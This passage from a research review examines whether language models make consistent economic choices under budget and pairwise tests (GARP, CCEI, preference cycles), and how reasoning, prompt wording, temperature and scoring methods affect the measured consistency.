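|---|---|---|---|---|
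| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 outscored the 347 Americans in a parallel experiment, whose averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. Reasoning could hardly have improved scores this close to 1. The other two formats lowered GPT-3.5's scores, leaving much more room for improvement. They also lowered people's scores, but by less.

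Inverting the prices also changed how the model responded to them. Chen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two goods' relative price and the relative amounts bought, which should be negative because people normally buy less of a good when its price rises. The correlation averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 with the original wording. With inverted prices, it was close to zero for risk and time, −0.50 for food and +0.27 for the social task, where the model tended to give more money to whichever person was more expensive to pay.

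### Could reasoning have undone the effect of the wording?

GPT-3.5 could convert the inverted prices when it was able to write out its working. To check that it understood the task, Chen and colleagues asked it what it would earn from 90 points in asset A if every 1.25 points returned a dollar. It wrote out 90/1.25 = 72 and gave the right payoff. They asked each of their test questions 25 times, and it always answered correctly.

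The sample answers to another question are less encouraging. The model was asked to divide 100 points between today and next month and to explain why. It gave 75 points to today when the returns were $0.80 and $0.20 per point, but only 40 when the same returns were written as 1.25 and 5 points per dollar. Its arithmetic was correct both times, but both answers gave the allocation before the calculation, so the calculation could not have influenced the choice.

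The estimated preferences suggest that the model's usual method may have required very little thought. Chen and colleagues looked for the utility function that best fitted its choices with the original wording and found nearly the same one in all four tasks. It is close to

√x_A + √x_B,

where x_A and x_B are the amounts of the two goods. To maximise this function, a chooser divides the points in proportion to the returns. With returns of $0.80 and $0.20, that means 80 points and 20 points, which is exactly how the model divided them in a sample answer about sharing money with a stranger. GPT-3.5 may simply have been copying the ratio of the two numbers in the question.

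Copying the ratio leads to a very different choice when the prices are inverted. If the question gives the numbers 1.25 and 5, the model puts 20 points in A and 80 in B, and gets $16 from each instead of $64 and $4. If the model did this every time, its choices would still satisfy GARP, because it would always get equal amounts of the two goods, and a preference for equal amounts is consistent.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the unfamiliar wording made the model fall back on an even split, because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in its training data. But a model that always spends 50 points on each good doesn't violate GARP either, and its rank correlation would be −1. Always splitting the payoffs evenly would be just as consistent. To score so low, the model must have changed its rule between rounds or followed no rule at all.

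A model that converts prices to returns in some rounds and splits its points in the ratio of the prices in others will contradict itself. Suppose A and B are priced at 1.25 and 5 points per dollar in one round. The model converts these prices to returns of $0.80 and $0.20 per point, puts 80 points in A and 20 in B, and gets $64 and $4. In another round the prices are 1 and 7, and the model splits its points in that ratio, putting 12.5 in A and 87.5 in B and getting $12.50 from each. In each round, it could have bought the other round's payoffs for fewer than 100 points, so each choice implies that it prefers the payoffs it chose to those it chose in the other round.

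The model's second-round choice, $12.50 from each asset, would have cost only 78 points in the first round. Its first-round choice, $64 and $4, would have cost 92 in the second. Each choice was within budget when the model picked the other, so the two contradict each other, and the CCEI is 0.92. Reasoning would remove this violation if it led the model to convert the prices in every round. If it led the model to convert them in only some rounds, it could create violations in a model that had been consistently copying the ratio.

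### A menu with the arithmetic already done

In the version with 11 options, the average CCEI for risk fell from 0.998 to 0.843, and 51% of the runs scored below 0.9. The options were pairs of payoffs, such as ($72, $2), so the model did not have to multiply points by returns. This suggests that most violations did not come from miscalculated payoffs, and so that reasoning may not help mainly by preventing arithmetic slips.

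The model chose the extremes of the menu much more often than it had chosen extreme allocations before. Chen and colleagues suggest that a list of options brings to mind "all or nothing" choices and leads the model to pick the first or last option. Always picking the last option would be consistent, because the model would put everything in the same asset every time. Switching between the first and last options can violate GARP. This happens if the model puts everything in A in one round and everything in B in another, even though A returns less and B returns more in the round where it chose A than in the round where it chose B.

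A chain of thought could help here by making the model compare the payoffs instead of relying on an option's position in the list. But the reasoning prompt in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment strengthened position bias, so written reasoning may make choices from a menu worse. The menu also left out the exchange rates, so its effect can't be attributed to the missing arithmetic alone.

### Twenty-five decisions in one prompt

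*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated the risk and social tasks with four non-reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the baseline condition, the models answered one question at a time, with all the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. A second condition put all 25 questions in a single prompt. A third kept the separate turns but offered 21 possible allocations, in steps of five points. The researchers ran each condition 100 times per model and task.

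| Model and task | Baseline CCEI | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
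| Qwen2.5 7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The single prompt made the two small models much less consistent. The researchers suggest that this format limits "sequential reasoning processes". If so, the result would be evidence that budget choices become more consistent when a model can work through them in steps.

This evidence is only indirect, however, because the models could not write out any reasoning in any condition. Each prompt required the two numbers in a fixed format, without notes or comments, so models wrote no more reasoning when answering one question at a time than when answering all 25 together.

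The single prompt also changed several other things. In the baseline condition, the model's answer directly followed each earlier question, so the model could repeat how it had handled similar prices. In the single prompt, the model could still see the allocations it had already written, but they were no longer next to their questions. It also had to produce 50 numbers per response instead of 2, and match each pair to the right question in a long list.

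Matching answers to the wrong rounds can greatly reduce a model's CCEI. Suppose asset A returns $1 per point and B returns $0.50 in one round, and the returns are reversed in another. A model that puts all 100 points in the better asset gets $100 both times, and its choices are consistent. If its two answers are swapped, it gets $50 from B in the first round and $50 from A in the second. In each round, 50 points would have been enough to get what it chose in the other. The CCEI therefore drops from 1 to 0.5, although the model's preferences and arithmetic haven't changed.

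The larger models don't fit the explanation well either. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher on the social task when all the questions came in one prompt, and both increases were statistically significant. Perhaps these models can do the steps without writing them down, but they may just be better at keeping track of a list, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Letting Llama and Qwen write a line of working before each of the 25 allocations would be more informative, since the layout would stay almost the same.

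Multiple choice raises the same difficulty. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still scored close to 1 with the same options, so steps of five points are too small to force serious violations. The options also listed points instead of payoffs, unlike the menu in the GPT-3.5 experiment, so the models still had to do the arithmetic. Llama and Qwen may have scored lower because they tended to pick options by their place in the list, or because the prompt was longer.

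### Larger numbers and random sampling

One of two smaller tests in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* multiplied all the returns by 10, 100 or 1,000. This leaves relative prices unchanged, so a model that divided its points as before would get the same CCEI. Qwen's score on the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 respectively, so its choices must have depended on the size of the numbers. A chain of thought that began by working out the ratio between the two assets' returns might well have prevented the drop.

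In the other test, they varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on any model's CCEI. Chen and colleagues also found that temperature made little difference for GPT-3.5. Random sampling therefore seems to explain few of the violations. In pairwise tests, reasoning can reduce cycles just by making a model's answers more repeatable, but to become more consistent in these budget tasks, the model would probably have to respond to prices more systematically.

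The system prompt for the risk task told the models to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", whereas the social task asked for solutions that they liked most. If a model takes "payoff" to mean the average payoff, its best choice is to put every point in the asset with the higher return. A model that finds this rule, with or without reasoning, will get a perfect score. An improvement on this task could therefore reflect better problem-solving, as with Tak and colleagues' gambles.

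### Expert roles

Researchers disagree about whether a model's assigned role affects its consistency. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested 14 roles, including a young child, a college-educated person and a mathematician, whose prompt listed the job's main tasks. None significantly changed the CCEI of any of the four models on either task. Chen and colleagues found that assigning GPT-3.5 a gender, age, education level or ethnicity had no effect on its consistency.

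According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that expert roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP, whereas the other researchers found no such reduction. Their high baseline scores can't explain the disagreement, because scores near 1 can still fall a long way, and they ran enough simulations to detect a difference of about 0.01. Differences in the models or the wording of the roles may explain it.

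If Wen's result holds, it is another sign that the wording of a reasoning prompt could change consistency on its own, since telling a model to act as an economist doesn't add reasoning steps to its answer.

### Moral questions with prices

Budget tests with money are easy for recent models. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Avner Seror gave 39 models a harder version based on five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose one of 100 answers, each made up of five numbers from 0 to 5, one for each question.

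All the answers offered in a round satisfied a linear constraint, which works like a budget. Agreeing more strongly with one statement might require agreeing less strongly with another. Some of the coefficients, which act as prices, were negative, so agreeing more with one statement could also require agreeing more with another. This makes sense for a survey because someone answering a moral question, unlike a shopper who always wants more, has an ideal answer that may lie anywhere on the scale.

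Even a perfectly consistent model could violate GARP on this test, since its preferred answer might be missing from the 100 on offer. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven models had a higher consistency score than 95% of the random choosers, and two of those seven had a higher score than 99%. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95% threshold. So some of the models showed real consistency, but 32 could not be clearly distinguished from random choosers.

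None of the seven that passed is a reasoning model. They include GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, but also Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Built-in reasoning and large size are evidently not necessary to pass. It is unknown whether built-in reasoning would help the models that failed.

This would be a good test of whether reasoning makes choices more consistent, because most of the scores have room to rise and arithmetic plays little part. Seror listed the permitted answers because language models often make mistakes when they have to work out which answers satisfy a constraint. If reasoning raised the scores, it would probably be because the model applied the same moral standard across rounds. Reasoning could also lower the scores if the model gave more weight to honesty in one round and to the common good in another.

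### Reasoning models in an investment game

*PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing how language-model agents behave in games, includes reasoning models in a budget task. Each model divides 100 points between two assets in 25 rounds, and the project repeats the game 30 times at temperature zero. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small reasoning model, had a perfect CCEI of 1.0, but so did GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3, which are not reasoning models. Another version of DeepSeek-R1, whose size is unclear, scored between 0.15 and 0.83. Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off, was in the group just below the top, but the project's documentation doesn't specify which setting was used.

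Even if these scores were reliable, they would be mixed evidence, because the project never compares the same model with and without reasoning. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored at opposite ends of the range, and non-reasoning models matched the better one.

The scoring also uses the wrong prices. The documentation treats the return on each point as the asset's price and the number of points as the quantity bought. But a higher return makes an asset cheaper, because each dollar from it takes fewer points. If an asset returns $0.50 per point, the correct price of a dollar from it is 2 points, not 0.5.

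The mistake can reverse the results. For example, the returns in the two earlier rounds are $1 and $0.50, and then $0.50 and $1.

| Strategy | Points in A and B, round 1 | Points in A and B, round 2 | CCEI with correct prices | CCEI with returns as prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the better asset | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half in each | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 1 | 1 |
| All in the worse asset | (0, 100) | (100, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |

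When returns are treated as prices, a sensible investor who always picks the asset with the higher return gets a low CCEI score, while one who always picks the asset with the lower return gets a perfect score. If the project's code follows its documentation, DeepSeek-R1's scores as low as 0.15 could come from good investments, and its 7B version's perfect score could come from splitting the points evenly regardless of the returns. We could tell from the allocations, but not from the CCEI scores alone.

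*PyGAAMAS* did vary a reasoning prompt in another task, a two-player game in which the model should choose the best reply to its opponent. The prompt told the model to consider how the opponent would respond to each of its own possible moves. It tended to help smaller models and often harmed larger ones, but the effect also depended on how much the model had to work out. In a version where the payoffs were close together and GPT-4.5 had to infer the best move from the description, its success rate rose from 0% to 66% with the prompt. When the description already gave the best move, the prompt reduced its success rate from 100% to 10%.

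## Does a consistent record show a preference or only a simple rule?

By Afriat's theorem, choices that satisfy GARP fit some utility function, but a chooser can make such choices without ever comparing the bundles. Andrews points out that if a model passes GARP, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational. To find out whether the model has a preference or just follows a rule, researchers have to look at how it behaves in other situations.

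### Rules that satisfy GARP

Each of the rules below satisfies GARP at any prices, because following it maximizes a standard utility function within the budget. The last two columns show the bundles each rule produces in two rounds with different prices and budgets.

| Rule | Utility function it imitates | Prices (1, 2), budget 12 | Prices (1, 1.5), budget 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend half on each good | x₁ · x₂ (Cobb–Douglas) | (6, 3) | (5.5, 3.67) |
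| Spend everything on the cheaper good | x₁ + x₂ (perfect substitutes) | (12, 0) | (11, 0) |
| Buy equal amounts | min(x₁, x₂) (Leontief) | (4, 4) | (4.4, 4.4) |

When the task is to divide 100 points, a model can follow the first rule by answering "50 and 50" every time, without reading the prices. To follow the second, it only has to identify which good has the higher return.

All three functions belong to one family,

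U = [αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight on the first good and ρ measures how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other. Setting α to one half and ρ to 1 gives the second rule. The first appears as ρ approaches 0, and the third as ρ goes to minus infinity. Chen and colleagues fitted this function, or a close relative of it, to GPT-3.5's choices and to those of their human subjects.

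GPT-3.5's α was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four tasks, and its ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52. The human estimates varied much more, with α between 0.51 and 0.74 and ρ between 0.33 and 0.98. When sharing money with a stranger, people put a weight of 0.74 on their own payoff, while GPT-3.5 weighted the two payoffs almost equally, as it did meat and tomatoes. Real preferences about such different things are unlikely to be this similar, so the estimates fit the suspicion that the model was copying the ratio of the returns.

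Chen and colleagues used the rank correlation between prices and purchases to check that the choices weren't simply clustered in one area, but copying the ratio or splitting evenly would each get a perfect result on that check.

### Switching between sensible rules

A model that switches between these rules can fail the consistency test even if each chain of thought looks sensible on its own. For example, it might reason in the first round of the table that spreading its money is prudent and buy (6, 3), then reason in the second round that the first good is better value and buy (11, 0).

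The bundle (11, 0) would have cost 11 in the first round, when the model spent 12. The bundle (6, 3) would have cost 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 in the second round, when the model spent 11. In each round, the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one the model bought, so the choices violate GARP. As both budgets shrink by the same proportion, the second round's comparison disappears before the first's, so the CCEI is 10.5/11, or about 0.955.

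A model could switch rules between these two rounds without violating GARP. For example, if it spends everything on the cheaper good in the first round and half on each good in the second, it buys (12, 0) and then (5.5, 3.67), and it could not have afforded either bundle in the other round. Of the six ways to use two different rules, two violate GARP, and in both, the model spends everything on the cheaper good in the second round. A model that picked one of the three rules at random in each round would therefore violate GARP 2/9 of the time. A test with 25 rounds has 300 pairs of rounds, so the same model would be much more likely to fail it.

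Reasoning afresh in each round could produce this pattern. A model that splits its points evenly without thinking scores 1.000, and it could score lower after it starts reasoning because it now considers the prices in each round.

### Ceilings and small lapses

GPT-4o already scored 1.000 on the risk task, so reasoning could not raise its score. GPT-3.5 had slightly more room to improve, since 95 of its 100 runs on that task had no violation. But even if reasoning removed every violation from another 100 runs, the improvement would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06, Fisher's exact test).

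Economists usually use a benchmark that Bronars proposed in 1987 to check that a budget task is demanding enough. They simulate choosers who pick a random point on each budget line and count how many violate GARP. In Chen and colleagues' test, 99.9% of the simulated choosers did. A model that satisfies GARP there is therefore very unlikely to be choosing at random, but it could still be making small mistakes, which are much harder to detect.

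Suppose a model splits its 100 points evenly in 24 rounds, with the return on each good drawn at random between $0.50 and $1.50 per point. In one more round, both goods return $1, and the model lapses and splits its points 60–40. With two goods, a violation always shows up in some pair of rounds, so GARP fails only if one of the other rounds has returns a and b such that

a + b ≤ 2 and 0.6/a + 0.4/b ≤ 1.

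The first condition means the model could have afforded the other round's payoffs when it lapsed, and the second means it could have afforded the lapse's payoffs in the other round. Only about 0.27% of the possible returns meet both conditions, so the whole test detects the lapse about 6% of the time. It would detect an 80–20 split about 82% of the time. Even when the test detects the smaller lapse, the CCEI can't fall below 0.995. Reasoning could therefore eliminate lapses of this smaller size and hardly change the results.

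A tougher benchmark would shuffle the model's own allocations among the rounds. If the shuffled answers violate GARP much more often than the originals, the model must have been adjusting its answers to the prices. A model that always answers "50 and 50" would score just as well after shuffling, so its perfect score would not show how it responds to prices.

### When a CCEI of 1 hides a violation

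Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This can happen when a bundle the model passed up costs exactly as much as the one it bought. Suppose a model buys (5, 5) at prices (1, 1), spending 10, and (2, 8) at prices (1, 2), spending 18. In the first round, (2, 8) would also have cost 10, so the choice reveals that (5, 5) is at least as good. In the second, the model bought (2, 8) when (5, 5) cost only 15, so the two choices together violate GARP. But if the first budget shrinks by any amount, (2, 8) is no longer affordable and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 1, although in the second round the model spent 3 more than it needed to for a bundle at least as good.

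Andrews proves that a suitable design avoids the problem. If the prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget, then with probability one the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds, because exact ties would require the prices to fall on a particular line. Experiments that leave earlier rounds in the conversation don't meet the last condition, because the model can react to earlier prices or repeat an earlier bundle. A simpler solution would be to report whether each record passes GARP alongside its CCEI.

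### Richer tests

Andrews also argues for tests with more goods and more budgets. Most experiments use two goods and about 25 rounds, partly because human subjects get tired, but language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply. With three or more goods, choices can also form longer cycles in which no two rounds contradict each other, so the test can detect more kinds of inconsistency.

Echenique and Saito introduced a stricter test for choices between risky assets in 2015. It checks whether every choice maximises expected utility under one set of beliefs about how likely each asset is to pay out and one utility function for money with diminishing or constant returns. Suppose a model buys payoffs of (5, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 12, and (4, 5) at prices (1, 1), spending 9. These choices satisfy GARP, because (4, 5) would have cost 13 at the first prices, more than the model spent.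 But they fail the stricter test, because the model bought more of the first asset and less of the second when the first was relatively more expensive. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models.

These tests would detect more lapses and more switching between rules, but a model that followed any one rule in the table would still pass. If each asset pays out half the time, a chooser with logarithmic utility would spend half on each, and one maximising expected value would put everything in the cheaper asset. Choosing equal payoffs is consistent with a very strong dislike of risk. A harder consistency test therefore can't distinguish a preference from a rule if the model can apply the same rule throughout.

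### Expected value in pairwise choices

The same difficulty arises in choices between gambles. Tak and colleagues offered models a sure amount between $10 and $100 or a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble as its expected value passed the sure amount. Models without thinking often responded only weakly to the difference. The thinking models maximised their money by default, without any instruction in the prompts to do so.

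A reasoning model could get perfect scores on both kinds of test by always choosing according to one formula, expected value. This rule prevents cycles in pairwise choices, and it satisfies GARP in a budget task with two equally likely assets.

Consistency that comes from a simple rule can be seen as a real gain in coherence. A utility function is itself a rule for ranking options, and economists don't require people to have calculated anything for their choices to count as rational. Someone who lets a model choose between investments will mostly care that its choices are predictable and that nobody can exploit them.

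A consistent record may also show only that the model has adopted a textbook method. A choice between a sure $20 and a 45% chance of $50 looks like a probability exercise, and a model that has learned to solve such exercises will calculate the expected value. We could then infer little from its consistency on these questions about its choices between options without numbers.

Another result from Tak and colleagues favours the simple-rule interpretation. When they told the thinking model to act as though it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Yet in their separate questionnaire, such emotional prompts lowered compliance with the axioms of rational choice only modestly. Never gambling is as consistent as always maximising expected value, so a sentence in the prompt can replace one rule with a very different one and barely change the consistency score.

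Reasoning can also lead a model to a bad rule. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B 27 questions about taking a smaller sum now or a larger one later. They raised the later sum to as much as 20 times the immediate one to find the point at which the model would wait. They found such a point on 26 questions without a chain of thought, but on only 10 with one. In one case the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving "immediate access to the money" as the reason, and it gave almost the same reason in question after question. Always taking the money now is transitive, so this behaviour would pass a test for cycles. With the larger Qwen3-8B, a chain of thought raised the number of questions with such a point from 8 to 12, so the effect isn't general.

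### Consistency in stated prices

If a model has a preference, it should also show up when the question is asked in other ways, such as by asking for prices. Tak and colleagues asked models for the highest price they would pay for small items such as a mug or an umbrella, and for the lowest price at which they would sell the same items after receiving them. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average but would sell for $5.17. At those averages, a trader could repeatedly sell it an item and buy it back, making $2.72 each time. People usually err in the other direction, asking for more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it.

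The researchers suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. When they described the item as a gift that someone else had asked to buy, the average selling price was still only $4.13. All the models they tested had selling prices below their buying prices. The researchers suggest that models may state what they consider a fair price instead of what the item is worth to them. Whatever the reason, the model did not value the mug on a single scale, even though it had compared gambles precisely.

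Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found similar contradictions in six models that judged what a described user would want. The researchers asked the models for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

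A model's answers should agree whether it values two offers separately or compares them directly. If the user would pay up to $300 for flight A and $400 for flight B, and the flights cost $250 and $320, then B is the better deal by $30. A model asked to compare the offers directly should therefore answer that B could cost $30 more before the two deals were equally good. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers for 48 pairs of offers per model. The share of pairs in which the answers differed by more than sampling error could explain ranged from 42% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in only one to six pairs per model.

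A model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent values for them. Suppose its answers put A's value $10 above B's, B's $10 above C's, and A's $50 above C's. The first two amounts imply that A is worth $20 more than C, not $50. A test for cycles would miss this inconsistency because the model's pairwise choices are still transitive.

Some of the disagreement may come from the test's assumption that an extra dollar matters equally to the user at any price. This is least plausible for the hotels, which cost $100 to $1,000 a night. For hotels, the best-fitting set of values left a typical error of 19% to 45% of the average price, compared with 2% to 6% for flights and apartments.

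Ford and colleagues turned reasoning off for Qwen and left the other models at their default settings, so they didn't compare any model with and without it. Qwen had the fewest detectable contradictions, but its remaining errors were about as large as the other models' for flights and apartments, and the largest of any model for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes contradictions harder to detect.

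### Coherence from a cutoff

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a time horizon, after which the money would no longer count. With a horizon of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time, so the researchers classed choosing it as coherent. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it every time or nearly every time.

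The Claude models almost never chose the larger sum when the horizon was under ten years, and almost always chose it at ten. Because the larger sum arrives after ten years, a model that reasoned about when the money arrives would make the same choices as one that followed a fixed cutoff ("under 10 years" means the smaller sum). The researchers conclude that these models follow the cutoff and don't reason about timing, but the choices alone can't distinguish between the two.

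The 20- and 50-year horizons provide better evidence, since both payments arrive in time. At these horizons, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options. This suggests that their coherence at shorter horizons didn't come from a stable way of valuing the payments. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in both orders 98% of the time at 50 years, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4, which the researchers describe as aware of the horizon. So the evidence that Opus uses a fixed cutoff is a pattern that correct reasoning would also produce. Changing the delivery date would show which explanation is right. If the larger sum arrived after seven years, a model with a fixed ten-year cutoff would still turn it down at a horizon of eight years, even though it would arrive in time.

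## What else changes when reasoning is switched on, and what would a clean test look like?

Switching on reasoning usually changes other things too, so a drop in cycles or GARP violations may have little to do with what the model writes as it reasons. Some of these other changes would make reasoning look more useful than it is, and others would hide a real benefit.

### Different training

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one mixes the effects of reasoning and training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) made three such comparisons in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, using 17 scores from cognitive science. The tests range from logic puzzles to questionnaires about the respondent's thinking style, and each score runs from 0 (least rational) to 1.

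| Reasoning model | Average score | Ordinary model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.77 | GPT-4o | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 |

Whether reasoning appears to make models more rational depends on which pair is tested. The reasoning model scored higher in the OpenAI pair, but DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than V3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes overthink. But V3's lead comes almost entirely from three of the 17 scores: regret aversion, reasoning about rules with exceptions, and a questionnaire on which V3 described itself as a more rational thinker than R1 did. Training could easily change how a model describes itself without affecting its choices.

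Some of o1's largest gains over GPT-4o were on puzzles with right answers, such as spotting the odd one out among sets of letters (0.93 against 0.50). A model can improve on these puzzles and still make inconsistent choices between flats. Training could raise or lower the number of preference cycles, so a clean test has to use the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

### How much the model actually reasons

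A reasoning setting doesn't always control how much a model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested four reasoning models with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used none at the zero setting and an average of 437, 575 and 620 at the other three. GPT-5.1 also used none at zero, but about 117 at every other setting. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 tokens even when the limit was zero.

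DeepSeek-R1 reasoned whether the reasoning setting was on or off, so comparing the two conditions would probably have shown no effect. Kraishan excluded those results and used ordinary models from the same companies for comparison.

The study tested for cognitive biases using 30 decision problems, each in two versions. One version added something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan measured how far the addition moved the answer, as a share of the answer scale. On average, the reasoning models' answers moved 0.031 further than those of their ordinary counterparts, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The interval includes zero, so there was no reliable difference in either direction. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens.

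The measure ignores the direction of the movement, so random variation in the answers always increases it. Kraishan asked for ten answers to each version. Even if the irrelevant detail had no effect, answers that varied with a standard deviation of a tenth of the scale would produce an average measured movement of about 0.036. A model that became more variable when it reasoned would therefore look more biased.

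### High reasoning settings and preference reversals

A preregistered 2026 experiment, which its author describes as a work in progress, tested for preference reversals. In a preference reversal, someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but asks for more money to sell the gamble with the large prize. The experiment ran Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. Each model made the choice and set the two prices in separate conversations.

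Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and q the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price. If the answers are independent, a choice and a pair of prices disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

On average, disagreement between choices and prices fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest, and it fell in all four models. Some of the disagreement could come from random variation. For given values of p and q, disagreement can't be lower than the difference between them, which averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. The disagreement above this minimum fell from 14.2 points to 3.6, which accounts for about 60% of the improvement. This excess disappears when a model always makes the same choice or always prices the same gamble higher, so much of the improvement may have come just from more repeatable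 answers.

This is the most encouraging of the three results for reasoning, but none of the three studies measures cycles or GARP violations directly. A preference reversal would imply a cycle only if the model would exchange each gamble for the price it named. A model that misunderstands selling prices could produce many reversals even if its choices between gambles all fit a single ranking.

### The wording of the prompt

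A reasoning prompt adds an instruction, which can change the answers apart from any effect of the reasoning. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, the ordinary prompt also included an instruction, telling GPT-4 that it didn't need to explain its choice. Using a reasoning switch doesn't avoid the problem if the prompt also changes, as it did in the study by Ajayi and colleagues.

In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the changes in layout and wording that moved Qwen3 8B's transitivity score had a larger effect on some other models. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.994 with the main prompt and 0.893 with the compact one. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely moved (0.994 and 1.000), but its estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Wording could raise or lower a model's score, and its effect could be as large as any plausible effect of reasoning.

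Kraishan also tried adding one sentence that told the models to repeat every number in the question before answering. This slightly reduced the influence of irrelevant numbers on all five problems that tested for it, though the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). More thinking had produced no reliable reduction. If a reasoning prompt works, it may be because it directs the model's attention to something specific, and a shorter instruction might do the same.

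### Temperature

When a model answers with a single token, the log-odds of choosing A over B are (u_A − u_B)/τ, where u_A and u_B are the model's internal scores for the two answers and τ is the temperature. Suppose a model ranks three options, and the better option in each pair scores higher by the same amount.

| Temperature | Chance of picking the better option, for a gap of 1 | Resulting cycle rate |
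|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 10% |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Halving the temperature halves the number of cycles without changing the ranking. If the reasoning condition runs at a lower temperature than the non-reasoning condition, it will look more consistent than it should, and a higher temperature will have the opposite effect.

A clean test needs the same temperature in both conditions, but this doesn't make the noise equal, because with reasoning most of the randomness may come from the chain of thought instead of the final token. Researchers therefore also need to measure how often the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated in each condition.

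### Refusals, unreadable answers and ties

A triple is incomplete if any of its three answers is unusable. In Kraishan's experiment, the ordinary version of Qwen3 gave a raw quantity instead of an option number in 7.2% of its responses. If answers in a pairwise test were unusable independently at that rate, about 20% of triples would be incomplete.

The larger problem is that missing answers tend not to be random. Suppose 80% of triples are easy and form cycles 1% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and form cycles 20% of the time. The overall rate is 4.8%. If reasoning changes none of the choices but makes the model run out of tokens on half of the hard triples, the rate among the remaining triples falls to 3.1%. If the model instead refuses hard questions only when reasoning is off, the bias makes reasoning look worse.

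A model can also put much of its probability on answers outside the permitted options. Llama 3.1 70B put 24% of its probability on tokens other than "A" or "B" with Buchanan and Foster's main prompt, and 33% with a paraphrase of it. Editing the conversation history, as in the 2023 experiment with GPT-4, produces more usable answers, but they only show what a model chooses after it has agreed to choose.

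Allowing "Indifferent" as an answer adds another source of error, because occasional ties lower a transitivity score and constant ties make it perfect. A better test would offer only two options and infer near ties from repeated answers. Researchers should also report missing answers separately for each condition, and check whether the result holds both when every incomplete triple counts as a cycle and when none does.

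### Earlier choices in the conversation

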